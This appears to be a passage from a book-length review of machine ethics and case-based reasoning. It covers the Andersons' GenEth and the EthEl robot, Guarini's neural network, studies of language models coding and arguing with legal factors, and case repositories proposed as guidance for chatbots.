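- A duty is an obligation to maximise or minimise a feature. An integer gives the degree to which an action satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) the duty.
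- An action is a list of these integers, one for each duty.
- A case compares two actions. It is the list of differences between their values on each duty. In a positive case, the program subtracts the worse action's values from the better one's, and in a negative case it does the reverse.
- A principle is a set of clauses, each of which gives a lower bound for the difference on every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences meet all the bounds of at least one clause.

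If Δdᵢ is the difference on duty i and vⱼ,ᵢ the bound for that duty in clause j, the principle p has this form:

p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₘ ≥ v₁,ₘ) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ vₙ,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₘ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

The Andersons' main example is a car that can take control from its driver. Suppose a driver keeps drifting in and out of his lane on an empty road. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) on preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving him alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist thinks the car should take control, so the positive case is the first set of scores minus the second, (0, 2, −2), and the negative case is the reverse, (0, −2, 2).

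GenEth then searches for a principle as follows:

1. Start with one clause whose bounds are all as low as they can be. It covers every case, positive and negative.
2. Raise the bounds until the clause covers no negative case.
3. If this leaves some positive cases uncovered, add another clause with the lowest bounds, and raise them until it covers no negative case but at least one of the remaining positive ones.
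4. Repeat until the clauses cover all the positive cases.

Before the case of the drifting driver, the ethicist had entered one in which a driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The car should not take control, which gives the differences (0, 0, 2), and GenEth only had to raise the lower bound for autonomy from −2 to −1. That rule does not cover the drifting driver, because taking control from him has a difference of −2 in autonomy. With both cases, GenEth produces two clauses: a difference of at least −1 in both staying in lane and autonomy, or a difference of at least 1 in staying in lane.

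### The dialogue with an ethicist

The ethicist's part is larger than entering verdicts. Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, go through a dialogue about a machine that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, it can notify an overseer or let the matter rest. The ethicist considers four situations:

| If the patient does not take the medicine | Verdict | What the ethicist adds |
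|---|---|---|
| He will come to harm | Notify | A duty to minimise harm |
| He will miss a small benefit | Do not notify | Duties to maximise benefit and respect for autonomy |
| He will miss a considerable benefit | Notify | A wider scale for benefit, from −2 to 2 |
| He will miss a small benefit, and he does not respond to the reminder at all | Notify | A duty to maximise interaction |

In the second situation, the better action is the one that brings no benefit, so GenEth infers a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this absurd suggestion, and the program switches to a duty to maximise benefit. But now the better action does not satisfy any duty better than the other action does. GenEth does not allow this, so it prompts the ethicist for another feature. The ethicist supplies respect for autonomy and also adds it to the first situation.

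In the third situation, she initially enters the same values as in the second but gives the opposite verdict. GenEth detects the contradiction and prompts her either to change a verdict or to identify a difference between the situations. She resolves it by widening the scale for benefit. The fourth situation contradicts the second in the same way, and she resolves this by adding a new duty. Revising the representation like this resembles distinguishing a precedent, except that the difference is then used to describe all later cases.

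After the fourth situation, GenEth's principle is that notifying is preferable if at least one of these holds:

- It does better by at least 1 on minimising harm.
- It does better by at least 1 on maximising interaction.
- It does better by at least 3 on maximising benefit.
- Its differences are at least −1 on harm, −3 on benefit, −1 on autonomy and −1 on interaction.

The Andersons report that before they added the fourth situation, the principle gave answers equivalent to MedEthEx's, although nobody had specified which duties GenEth should use.

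### Two verdicts and three rules

Several principles usually fit the same verdicts, as Sunstein showed with the copilot, and GenEth has to settle on one. Suppose a care robot has two duties, to prevent harm and to respect autonomy, with possible differences from −2 to 2. Ethicists have given two verdicts:

- They prefer an action that does better than its rival by 1 on harm and worse by 1 on autonomy: (1, −1).
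- They also prefer an action that does worse by 1 on harm and better by 2 on autonomy: (−1, 2).

The most cautious principle has one clause for each verdict, with the tightest possible bounds. One action is then preferable if its two differences are at least 1 and −1 respectively, or at least −1 and 2. This is a fortiori reasoning, as in the result model of precedent.

Now the robot faces a larger conflict, in which one action is better than the other by 2 on harm and worse by 2 on autonomy, written (2, −2). The cautious principle doesn't favor either action, because neither of its clauses covers (2, −2) or its reverse, (−2, 2).

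GenEth's search leads to a different principle. The negative cases are (−1, 1) and (1, −2). To exclude them, a clause that covers (1, −1) must require at least 0 on harm and at least −1 on autonomy. A clause that covers (−1, 2) must require at least 2 on autonomy to exclude (−1, 1). This also excludes (1, −2), so the bound on harm stays at its minimum. The principle is therefore "at least 0 on harm and at least −1 on autonomy, or at least 2 on autonomy". The action at (2, −2) meets neither clause, but its rival, at (−2, 2), meets the second. Under this principle, the robot should respect the patient's autonomy and let the harm happen.

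A weighted sum gives the opposite result. The ethicists' preference for (1, −1) means harm must weigh more than autonomy, and (2, −2) is the same conflict at twice the size, so the sum must again be higher for preventing the harm.

| Rule that fits both verdicts | Winner at (2, −2) |
|---|---|
| Tightest clauses | None |
| GenEth's search | The rival, which respects autonomy |
| Any weighted sum | The action that prevents harm |

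The ethicists never considered this conflict and could decide it either way without contradicting themselves, so the robot's choice depends entirely on the search rule. GenEth raises bounds only as far as it must, which here leaves no limit on how much harm a large gain in autonomy can justify.

The same habit leads GenEth's principle to cover both (0, −1), an action that is equal on harm and worse on autonomy, and its reverse. This is plainly an error, because it makes each of the two actions preferable to the other. The Andersons discuss a similar fault in an example with one duty, and so they call verdicts on untested cases provisional. One more case from the ethicist would correct the error but would not change the answer at (2, −2). GenEth prompts its user for cases with combinations of duties it has not yet covered, but the user must be diligent enough to enter this one before the robot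 encounters it.

### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test compares a program's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's, much as Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. The Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases used to train GenEth, and the rest were new. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or about 88 per cent of the time.

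One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on every question. The Andersons admit that this was to be expected for the training cases. The other four agreed 25, 25, 24 and 21 times, a total of 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent.

The Andersons also point out that a majority of the five ethicists sided with the program on every question, and they conclude that there was a consensus. But the 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with no more than two on any question, so six questions must have had two dissenters each. Since the project's ethicist never dissented, the four independent ethicists split evenly on those six questions, which shows little consensus among them.

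The ethicists disagreed most about the case of a patient refusing treatment, which is MedEthEx's dilemma. The Andersons had chosen biomedical ethics in 2006 partly because they thought its experts agreed more than those in other fields. In 2014 they said the ethicists disagreed because the question was ethically sensitive and a machine was less likely to face it.

The test gives some evidence that other ethicists accept the verdicts GenEth learned from. It is weaker evidence that GenEth generalises well, because the overall figure includes the training cases as well as new questions. If each question offered only the two actions of its dilemma, guessing would have matched about half the answers. The ethicists also judge only the choices, so they could agree with every one and still reject the principle behind them. Different rules can lead to mostly the same choices, as the points rule and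 MedEthEx's rule do on 17 of their 18 cases.

The Andersons expect that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features would raise the score. It probably would, but it would also tell the ethicists which features GenEth uses, and the test should check whether they see those features unprompted.

### The eldercare robot

The Andersons had already put MedEthEx's principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients to take their medicine. An overseer entered when the medicine was due, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to disappear. The robot used this information to calculate how far each available action satisfied or violated each duty as time passed, and chose the action that ranked highest. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*,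 Anderson and Anderson (2015) say they believe this was the first robot to use an ethical principle to decide what to do.

They also imagine a more capable robot, EthEl, in a home for elderly people. EthEl charges its batteries in a corner until helping the residents becomes more important than maintaining itself. It reminds a man to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is busy talking and says he will take it later, and EthEl accepts this because his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. Later, when he is about to be in a lot of pain, EthEl reminds him again. He ignores the reminder, and EthEl fetches a nurse.

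The man refuses in much the same way both times, but the stakes are higher the second time. A list of forbidden actions would not handle this well, since accepting a postponement is right at noon and wrong a few hours later. The Andersons stress that a robot that ranks its options can also find reasons to help someone, whereas a list of prohibitions only covers what to avoid.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a version with more duties, including keeping commitments, staying ready for work and preventing patients from remaining immobile. This version can explain a choice by stating how two options compared on each feature and citing the clause that decided between them. The Andersons add that someone could trace the clause back to the cases that produced it. A nurse could then learn which verdict led EthEl to fetch her, much as the childminding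 robot could cite the mother's decision.

In the prototype, people supplied the information that was hardest to determine. Once someone has entered that a missed dose does considerable harm after four hours, the robot can apply the principle with simple arithmetic. Distinguishing an absent-minded "later" from a considered refusal is harder, and the principle does not help the robot do this.

### Where ethicists disagree

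The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have no consensus about what is right. They do not think this would rule out much, because people are "more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat us" than on how to treat each other. When ethicists disagree, they can use GenEth to find out whether they see different features in a case, judge the same features to be present to different degrees, or weigh them differently.

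In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) reply that a machine can't avoid the moral question by not acting, because inaction can itself be right or wrong. If EthEl does nothing because ethicists disagree about whether it should fetch a nurse, the patient is in the same position as if the robot had decided not to fetch one. They add that society would also lose the benefits of the machines it held back, such as self-driving cars that could prevent accidents.

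MedEthEx suggests a partial answer. It was an adviser, and Anderson and colleagues considered it an advantage that an adviser can leave difficult decisions to its user. A robot in a care home could do the same if a nurse is nearby and there is time to ask. A car that is about to hit something has no time to consult anyone, so its designers have to choose its default behavior even if there is no consensus.

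The Andersons' policy also fits poorly with their search method. GenEth's principle gave an answer at (2, −2), a case the ethicists had not been asked about, without indicating that this answer was less secure than the others. The tightest clauses would have left the case open, and the robot could have referred it to a person. In MedEthEx's dilemma, such clauses leave only two of the 18 cases open. With more duties and few verdicts, they would leave many more open, and the robot would often have to ask for help.

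### A small universe and a built-in theory

In his 2007 talk *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, the machine ethicist Wendell Wallach called MedEthEx "a lovely, little logical system" that works in "a very confined ethical universe", and put the number of cases at 16. The Andersons had deliberately confined it to a dilemma with few duties, in a field they knew, where the program's users would have the information it needed. A small domain also makes it possible to check every case.

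GenEth can add duties and move to new domains, so Wallach's remark does not apply to it in the same form. But a larger range of possible cases is harder to check. For assisted driving, the Andersons use five duties and six verdicts. With the scales those verdicts require, the differences can combine in 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 ways. Many of these combinations will never occur on a road, but some dangerous ones will.

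One clause of the driving principle makes an action preferable if it scores at least 1 higher than the alternative on staying in lane, regardless of the other duties. Another clause does the same for preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and steer back. Steering back is preferable under the first clause, but letting him swerve is preferable under the second. The principle therefore contradicts itself on this case, although it is consistent on its six training cases. The Andersons say that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might do and that more would refine the principle. An ethicist could settle the swerve case quickly, but only after someone had thought of it.

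A different criticism is that whoever chooses the duties has already adopted a theory. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes MedEthEx as resting on Beauchamp and Childress's principles, which it treats as a more specific theory of prima facie duties. In 2015 the Andersons openly listed a foundation in ethical theory among the requirements of their approach. They prefer Ross's theory because it combines duties about consequences with duties of other kinds. They reply that GenEth, to minimise bias, assumes only that there are features, degrees and duties, and leaves the ethicist to specify them. In the dialogue about medicine, the ethicist introduced autonomy because she needed it to explain her verdict.

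This is a good answer for the list of duties, but the format still makes assumptions. Each duty always counts in the same direction, so GenEth can't record that giving someone a benefit might sometimes count against an action, for instance if the benefit is a sadist's enjoyment. The program also uses only differences, so raising a patient's protection from −2 to 0 counts the same as raising it from 0 to 2, although many people would consider it more urgent to get someone out of serious danger than to make a safe person safer. An ethicist who notices these limits can work around them by defining further features.

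GenEth also needs ethicists to agree on the relevant features of a case, as well as on what to do. A utilitarian and a Kantian might both say that the machine should not notify anyone when a patient declines a small comfort. The Kantian would record this as respect for autonomy, while the utilitarian might record it as sparing the patient an annoyance, which comes under harm. GenEth would learn different principles from their records and might later give them different advice. The Andersons assume that ethicists agree on both the features and the action in many cases. That seems plausible for medicine reminders, but it is a stronger assumption than assuming only an incompletely theorized agreement on outcomes.

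### Guarini's network: verdicts without a stated principle

The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a program on moral cases without having it produce a principle. His work came out of a debate in moral philosophy between generalists, who think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists, who deny this (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, 2016). Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, had suggested that artificial neural networks might show how people can learn right from wrong without principles. These networks learn by adjusting numerical weights on the connections between many simple units, without anyone writing rules into them.

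Guarini's first network learned from 22 cases about two people, Jack and Jill. In Wallach's examples, Jack may kill Jill if this saves innocent lives, but not if he does it to make a lot of money. A later version, which Guarini described in 2013, had 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Each case combined an agent, an act (killing or allowing to die), and a motive or consequence. The network received a case one phrase at a time, kept a record of what it had already processed, and then classified the act as permissible or impermissible. It learned much better when Guarini also corrected it on the incomplete descriptions.

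Without being told which cases were alike, the network developed a measure of similarity as a by-product of learning the verdicts. Guarini examined this with an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which someone kidnaps you and connects you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman who is pregnant because of rape may have an abortion, since in both cases force has made one life dependent on another. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, but killing for the same reason as impermissible.

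The network classified the killing as impermissible, as it had learned to do. But by the statistical measure of distance that Guarini chose, its internal representation of this kind of case was closer to those of permissible cases than to those of impermissible ones. He explains that killing counts towards impermissibility and escaping a burden counts towards permissibility. Escaping a burden has more weight in the network's internal representation, but killing has more weight in its final output. On this account, a person could agree with the network's classification and still be drawn to Thomson's analogy.

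Guarini calls such considerations contributory standards. Each always counts in the same direction, but how much it counts can vary with the circumstances. He concludes that the network does not support Dancy's rejection of all standards, because its behaviour makes more sense if standards of this kind are implicit in its weights. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises similar doubts about whether networks help Dancy's case. GenEth's duties also keep their direction, so the two very different methods have a similar structure, although the Andersons built it in and Guarini inferred it afterwards.

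Guarini concluded from his early simulations that a network might manage non-trivial classification of cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was more problematic. When people revise a moral judgement, they often compare two cases that differ in a single respect and ask whether that difference should matter. This requires them to state the difference and what they think it contributes, whereas the network only classifies cases. Guarini suggests that a second system could extract the standards from the network's weights, examine them and feed the result back, but the extraction could go wrong, and he did not build such a system into the network.

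An ethicist who changes her mind about the man with the growth on his face can revise that verdict in GenEth, rerun the search and see which clauses of the principle differ. She would still have to check the other cases those clauses cover, because a changed bound on benefit applies to every patient.

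## Language models and the work of describing cases

An ethicist had to turn a patient's story into numbers before GenEth could learn from a refusal of treatment. People also had to code cases for the older programs, describing disputes as factors for CATO, dilemmas as reasons for Truth-Teller and opinions as sequences of events for SIROCCO. This coding is slow, which helps explain why CATO had only 148 cases. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, might take over the coding because they can read a court's opinion in seconds.

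Describing cases involves two tasks. One is identifying a known factor in a text, for example deciding whether the distillery's drink means that the factor "identical products" applies in Mason's dispute. The other is deciding what should count as a factor at all, as Rissland and Ashley did when they took HYPO's dimensions from law journals. A paralegal could do the first task using CATO's list of 26 factors without asking whether the list was right.

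### SMILE

Brüninghaus and Ashley tried to automate factor spotting long before today's language models. Their program SMILE, described in *Automatically Classifying Case Texts and Predicting Outcomes* (2009), looked for CATO's factors in short summaries of trade secret cases. People marked the sentences that showed a factor, and the program learned a separate classifier for each factor from these examples. Because names carry no legal information, SMILE could replace them with roles, changing "Mason told the agent" to something like "plaintiff told defendant".

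SMILE passed the factors to IBP, which predicted the winner. Together they could turn a written summary into a prediction with reasons, but SMILE was much the weaker of the two. It had fewer than 200 cases to learn from, which left very few examples of any factor that was rare among them. A language model has already been trained on many descriptions of locked doors and broken promises before it is given the definition of a factor.

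### Looking for factors inside a model

*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) examined whether CATO's factors correspond to anything inside three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. As a model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. Zhang and Ashley trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the passage contained a given factor. They scored the classifier by how reliably it ranked passages with the factor above passages without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For all 26 factors in all three models, the classifier scored at least 0.998 at the best layer.

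They then used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's numbers as thousands of candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. In each model's middle layer, the best single feature for a factor scored about 0.95 on average and the best five together about 0.99. Five features picked at random scored between 0.53 and 0.58.

However, a classifier that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words was also nearly perfect, so the models may contain information about the factors or just about the vocabulary that usually goes with them. The passages were also unusually clear. One language model wrote each passage, two to four sentences long, to express a particular factor. A second model labelled the passages, a third settled disagreements, and Zhang and Ashley kept a passage only if this process confirmed the intended factor. A person who checked 220 passages without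 seeing the labels agreed with the labels on 217.

This procedure removes the passages that people would argue about. A company that keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls has plainly taken no security measures. If it also locked the office at night, a lawyer could argue either way, and the procedure would be more likely to remove the passage. In Hart's terms, the test covers the core of each factor and leaves out most of the penumbra.

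CATO has separate factors for information that someone could reverse-engineer and information that the defendant did reverse-engineer. The distillery could have worked out Mason's recipe from the drink, but it got the recipe from Mason, so a program that confused the two factors would misdescribe his case. In the smallest of the three models, the same feature was the best single predictor of both factors, while the other two models had a different best feature for each. Zhang and Ashley suggest testing passages that change the legally important facts while keeping the wording similar, and moving on to full judicial opinions. They acknowledge that their models are small by current standards.

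### Past cases left as text

A designer could also leave the past cases as they are and have a language model read them only when a new case arrives. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, tried this on invented credit card applications. They listed ten factors, five for approving an application and five for rejecting it. Someone describes the new application using these factors, while the past applications remain short narratives.

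Their system works in three steps:

1. For each past case, a language model judges whether the new application's factors cover everything in the story. If they don't, the system ignores that case.
2. For each remaining case, the model picks out which of the new application's factors appear in the story.
3. A conventional program compares the resulting lists and derives a verdict.

The third step starts from a default verdict, such as rejection. A past case with the opposite verdict can defeat the default, and a more detailed case can defeat a less detailed one whose factors it includes. Suppose a bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history but approved another who had a limited credit history, an insufficient income and a long, stable employment history. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. Only the first case applies to her, because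 she lacks two of the second applicant's factors, so the program rejects her. The program doesn't take into account which side a factor favours. Horty's result model does, and it would leave the decision open because her good relationship with the bank favours her and the first applicant didn't have one.

The researchers compared this system with a single prompt that gave the model all the past cases and asked for the outcome. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the verdict that the formal method gives when it has the true factors. GPT-4o's results were as follows, with the first figure in each pair for a default of rejection and the second for a default of approval:

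| Factors in the new application | Past cases that really apply | Three-step system correct | Single prompt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 6% | 24%, 46% | 54%, 60% |
| 8 | 25% | 74%, 66% | 46%, 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 98%, 96% | 18%, 80% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that combining language models with formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows, but there is a simpler explanation for much of the improvement. The model tended to judge that past cases applied even when they didn't. This is usually a mistake when an application has six factors, but an application with all ten covers every past case, so "yes" is always the right answer in the bottom row. The three-step system did best there because judging whether past cases apply, its hardest step, had become trivial.

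The comparison also puts the single prompt at a disadvantage, because the model sometimes just counted the factors for and against an applicant. This differs from the formal method but is a natural way to decide on a credit card application. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the other model in the study, showed a similar pattern.

Extracting the factors was unreliable even in these short stories. The researchers had kept a story only if a model could extract exactly the intended factors from it. When they later used the same prompt on the past cases that really applied, the extraction was correct only about 80 per cent of the time.

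In the first step, a model also has to decide what counts as a factor, although it is prompted only to check whether a list of factors covers a story. For one story, the researchers told a language model to include two factors, a low debt-to-income ratio and a history of missed payments, and to leave out the other eight. It wrote about Sarah, who is middle-aged, has manageable expenses, missed some bills years ago and is applying to a bank that is new to her. To agree that the two factors cover her case, a model has to judge that her age and her lack of history with the bank don't matter.

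### From distinctions to significant distinctions

Suppose that somebody has already coded the cases correctly. A language model might still be unable to reason with the factors as CATO does. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested this by splitting the search for an important difference between two cases into three tasks:

1. Find every distinction between the precedent and the new case.
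2. Given one distinction, use CATO's factor hierarchy to work out whether one side can emphasise it and whether the other can downplay it.
3. List all the significant distinctions, which are those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot downplay.

In their example, a company that took no security measures lost to a former employee. A second company, which also took none, now sues an employee. It has waived its employees' confidentiality agreement, but this employee knew that the information was confidential. His knowledge is the only difference that counts as a distinction, because the waiver makes the company's case weaker than the precedent. Nothing in the precedent showed that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, so the company can emphasise the distinction. The distinction is significant because the employee also has no comparable factor with which to downplay it. The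 example's hierarchy places the waiver and the employee's knowledge under different concerns, so they do not interact, although a judge might think that the knowledge means little after the waiver.

Each task had 253 invented problems, with four factors in each case. All six models found every distinction in every problem. They did less well on the other two tasks:

| Model | Judged one distinction correctly | Listed all significant distinctions correctly | Four independent judgements would give |
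|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 23% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 79% | 34% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 11% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary version | 30% | 0% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues call the drop in the third task a collapse. Part of it is due to the marking, since a list with one mistake scores zero. The last column shows the score to expect if a problem has four distinctions, as their detailed example does, and the model judges each as accurately as in the second task. This is only a rough guide, because the number of distinctions varies between problems. For the reasoning version of Qwen3, the marking rule accounts for nearly the whole drop. GPT-5 did far worse than the expected score, so it seems to have had trouble keeping several distinctions in order.

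In one problem, gpt-oss-120b called the defendant's identical product a significant distinction because it found nothing else in the precedent that supported the plaintiff on the same issue. It missed that the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques, which supported the plaintiff on that issue through another path in the hierarchy.

The study's title refers to its finding that models used more tokens, the units of text they read and write, on wrong answers than on right ones. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. The pattern is less consistent than the researchers claim, because Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both of the harder tasks. The pattern also doesn't show that longer reasoning makes answers worse, since hard problems probably cause both more reasoning and more mistakes. A comparison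 of the two versions of Qwen3 suggests that reasoning step by step helps a great deal.

The models tested date from mid-2025, and newer ones may well score higher. But a designer can already list significant distinctions without a language model, once someone has coded the cases. The researchers did this with a conventional program that applies the rules exactly, which is how they produced their answer key. A language model is therefore useful mainly for reading the cases and coding them.

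### Three-ply arguments with nothing to argue

HYPO produced a point, a response and a rebuttal only if its case base supported them. When a language model writes the same three parts, nothing in its design prevents it from inventing a factor or arguing without any basis.

In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (May 2025), Zhang, Gray and colleagues gave eight models a dispute and two precedents, each coded with about 12 of CATO's factors. Another model, GPT-4.1, then listed the factors that each model's argument attributed to each case. When there was something to argue, false attributions were less than 10 per cent of the number of factors in the cases, and less than 3 per cent for GPT-4o, even when the researchers swapped the order of the precedents. The most common mistake was omission. With the precedents in their usual order, GPT-4o mentioned 85 per cent of the available factors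 and GPT-4o-mini only 42 per cent. Leaving factors out isn't always a fault, since a good advocate omits facts that help neither side's point, but in some arguments the models missed factors that the plaintiff shared with the winning precedent.

The researchers also included 30 problems in which the dispute shared no factor with either precedent. They instructed the models to say so and stop in such cases. GPT-4o did this in 26, while Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o-mini never did. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, then argued that security measures were present in both cases.

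Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, added a checker, which is a further call to the same model. It looks for factors that the argument has invented and can stop the argument altogether. Another call improves the wording. Four models appear in both studies, and they abstained in the following shares of the problems without common factors:

| Model | Zhang and colleagues | Zhang and Ashley, without checker | Zhang and Ashley, with checker |
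|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 6% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0% | 0% | 42% |

The checker helped every model, but the first two columns differ almost as much as the last two. GPT-4o went from nearly always abstaining to never abstaining. The second study used different prompts and only four to six factors per case, and GPT-4o never abstained even with a version of the prompt that stressed abstaining. A lawyer therefore can't infer from one test that a model will decline to argue in another setting.

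Zhang and Ashley also wanted models to abstain when precedents shared factors with the dispute but had the wrong outcomes for their assigned roles. The models abstained in 73 to 92 per cent of these problems with the checker, compared with fewer than 10 per cent without it. Abstaining is less clearly right here. In the study's example, the plaintiff's weakness is a non-disclosure agreement that didn't specify what was confidential, but in one of the precedents a plaintiff won despite an equally vague agreement. Citing such a precedent to show that a weakness isn't fatal is one of CATO's eight argument moves, and HYPO used Data General in the same way for Crown.

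For problems with no common factors, a few lines of ordinary code are a more reliable remedy than a second model, because the cases are lists and the code can check whether two lists overlap. This check can't help if a model misread the facts when making the lists. Zhang and Ashley assume that factors have been defined and extracted before their system starts, and describe this as a simplification of a complex task of interpretation.

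### Deciding what should count

People had chosen the factors in all these experiments. CATO's list was about 30 years old, and Fungwacharakorn and colleagues wrote their own. Their ten factors include "young age" as a reason to reject an applicant. A model could identify young applicants perfectly, but that would not help anyone decide whether a bank should hold their age against them.

Some researchers have begun to use language models for this task too. According to Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, Morgan Gray and others first had models identify relevant factors in case descriptions, then studied how models could discover new factors in a collection of cases, and in 2025 had them estimate a factor's magnitude. Estimating magnitude would restore distinctions that CATO gave up, such as the difference between telling seven outsiders and telling 100.

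A language model that reads thousands of judgments might well find a factor that the experts missed. If a feature recurs in cases that one side lost, courts may have treated it as a reason, or it may merely correlate with their decisions, as an applicant's neighbourhood might correlate with refusals of credit. Rissland and Ashley counted a fact as relevant if a court had expressly noted it in deciding a claim. A designer could apply the same standard to a language model by requiring it to quote the passage where the court relies on the fact. This would exclude many accidental patterns, but it would not exclude bad reasons that judges stated openly.

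In ethics, researchers have rarely tested whether models can find the relevant features for themselves. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Almost all used scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant features. The reviewers judged that only one, an interactive test from 2021, gave models a raw stream of information and required them to extract the relevant details.

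In the invented opinion about the footbridge, "An engineer finds cracked girders, and the owner does nothing" contains almost only relevant facts. At work, the same engineer might have an invoice, a 60-page inspection report with one line about hairline cracks, and an email in which the owner asks her to keep the findings private. A model that gives the right verdict on the short version might summarise these documents without mentioning the cracks. The problem is milder for ProEthica because it reads opinions in which a board has already discussed what matters.

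Snoswell and colleagues report that about a third of the papers tested in some way whether models attend to the right features, but that some did so only indirectly, by changing a scenario and checking whether the answer changed. That method can show that a model responds to a feature the researchers thought of, but not whether it would have identified one they left out.

Three-quarters of the papers compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, such as the judgement of experts or a crowd. Only three tested whether a model detects that it needs more information before it judges. The graduate student showed this skill by wondering whether a fund for free care could let Dr Lewis avoid lying.

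## Case repositories as guidance for language models

A company that runs a chatbot has to decide how the chatbot should respond to requests that call for judgment, such as a request for legal advice. Many developers write principles to guide these responses. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model grades possible answers against a written list of principles, and the developers use the grades to train the chatbot. But the principles contain open-textured terms such as "harmless", and someone still has to work out what that term means when a person uses the chatbot for therapy.

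*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding decided cases to the principles. A case repository is a case base in which each case pairs a request to an AI system with a verdict on which kinds of response are appropriate. Four researchers at the University of Washington and an independent attorney developed the proposal with funding from OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" grants.

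### From a forum post to a precedent

The team tried the process on legal advice, starting with 33 "seed cases", many from a Reddit forum where people ask legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of players across the United States asks what his legal strategy should include. His games are free, and he earns money from advertisements, small in-game purchases and the sale of user data.

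In August 2023, 20 legal experts met in six online workshops to discuss how an AI system should respond to such requests. They chose from five templates:

- a warning that the request may violate the content policy
- a refusal, with advice to see a professional
- a general answer without specific facts
- a detailed answer that cites facts, such as particular privacy laws
- a follow-up question, such as whether the games are meant for children

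The experts also named the considerations that influenced their choices. For the game company, these included whether it operates in states with privacy laws, whether its advertisers also collect data, whether any players are minors, what kind of data it collects and how its terms of service are worded. According to a University of Washington poster, the workshops produced 28 considerations in all. Feng and colleagues call them "key dimensions", but unlike HYPO's dimensions they have no direction. An expert who mentions minors has not said whether their presence makes a detailed answer better or worse, so that has to come from the public's judgments.

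Next, GPT-4 rewrites the seed case along one dimension at a time. For the advertisers, it produced three versions, in which they collect no data, collect data and keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. HYPO made up hypotheticals in a similar way, but GPT-4 is less exact, because all three versions also narrow the owner's question from legal strategy in general to privacy, advertising and consent. If people rated a detailed answer differently for the original case than for a variation, the cause might be the narrower question rather than the advertisers' behavior. Crowd workers can edit the generated cases, and an attentive one might notice that the question has changed.

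Other crowd workers each see a case with five responses, one per template, and rate every response from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm other people who ask the same question. The last question is useful because a worker may trust herself with a detailed legal answer but worry about what others would do with it. But most workers can't tell whether an answer cites the right laws, so a wrong answer that sounds confident could get a high rating.

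The system would use these precedents to answer new requests. Suppose the owner of a puzzle app asks for legal advice and mentions that his advertisers pass him data about his players. The system would retrieve the third version of the game company's case, look up which responses the public found appropriate, and answer in the same manner. This is still only a plan. According to the University of Washington's project page, the team still has to investigate how to choose the relevant cases and how to turn their ratings into instructions for an answer. The repository could not guide the answer to a request that resembles no stored case, but Feng and colleagues would add that request to the repository to help with later ones.

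### Testing cases against written rules

On the project page, the team announces a pilot study of the public's ratings but gives no results. No published test seems to compare a chatbot guided by such a repository with one guided by a constitution. The closest study is *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023, revised 2025), in which two members of the team compared past decisions with written rules as guidance for simpler decisions, namely moderating Reddit comments and rating how toxic social media posts are.

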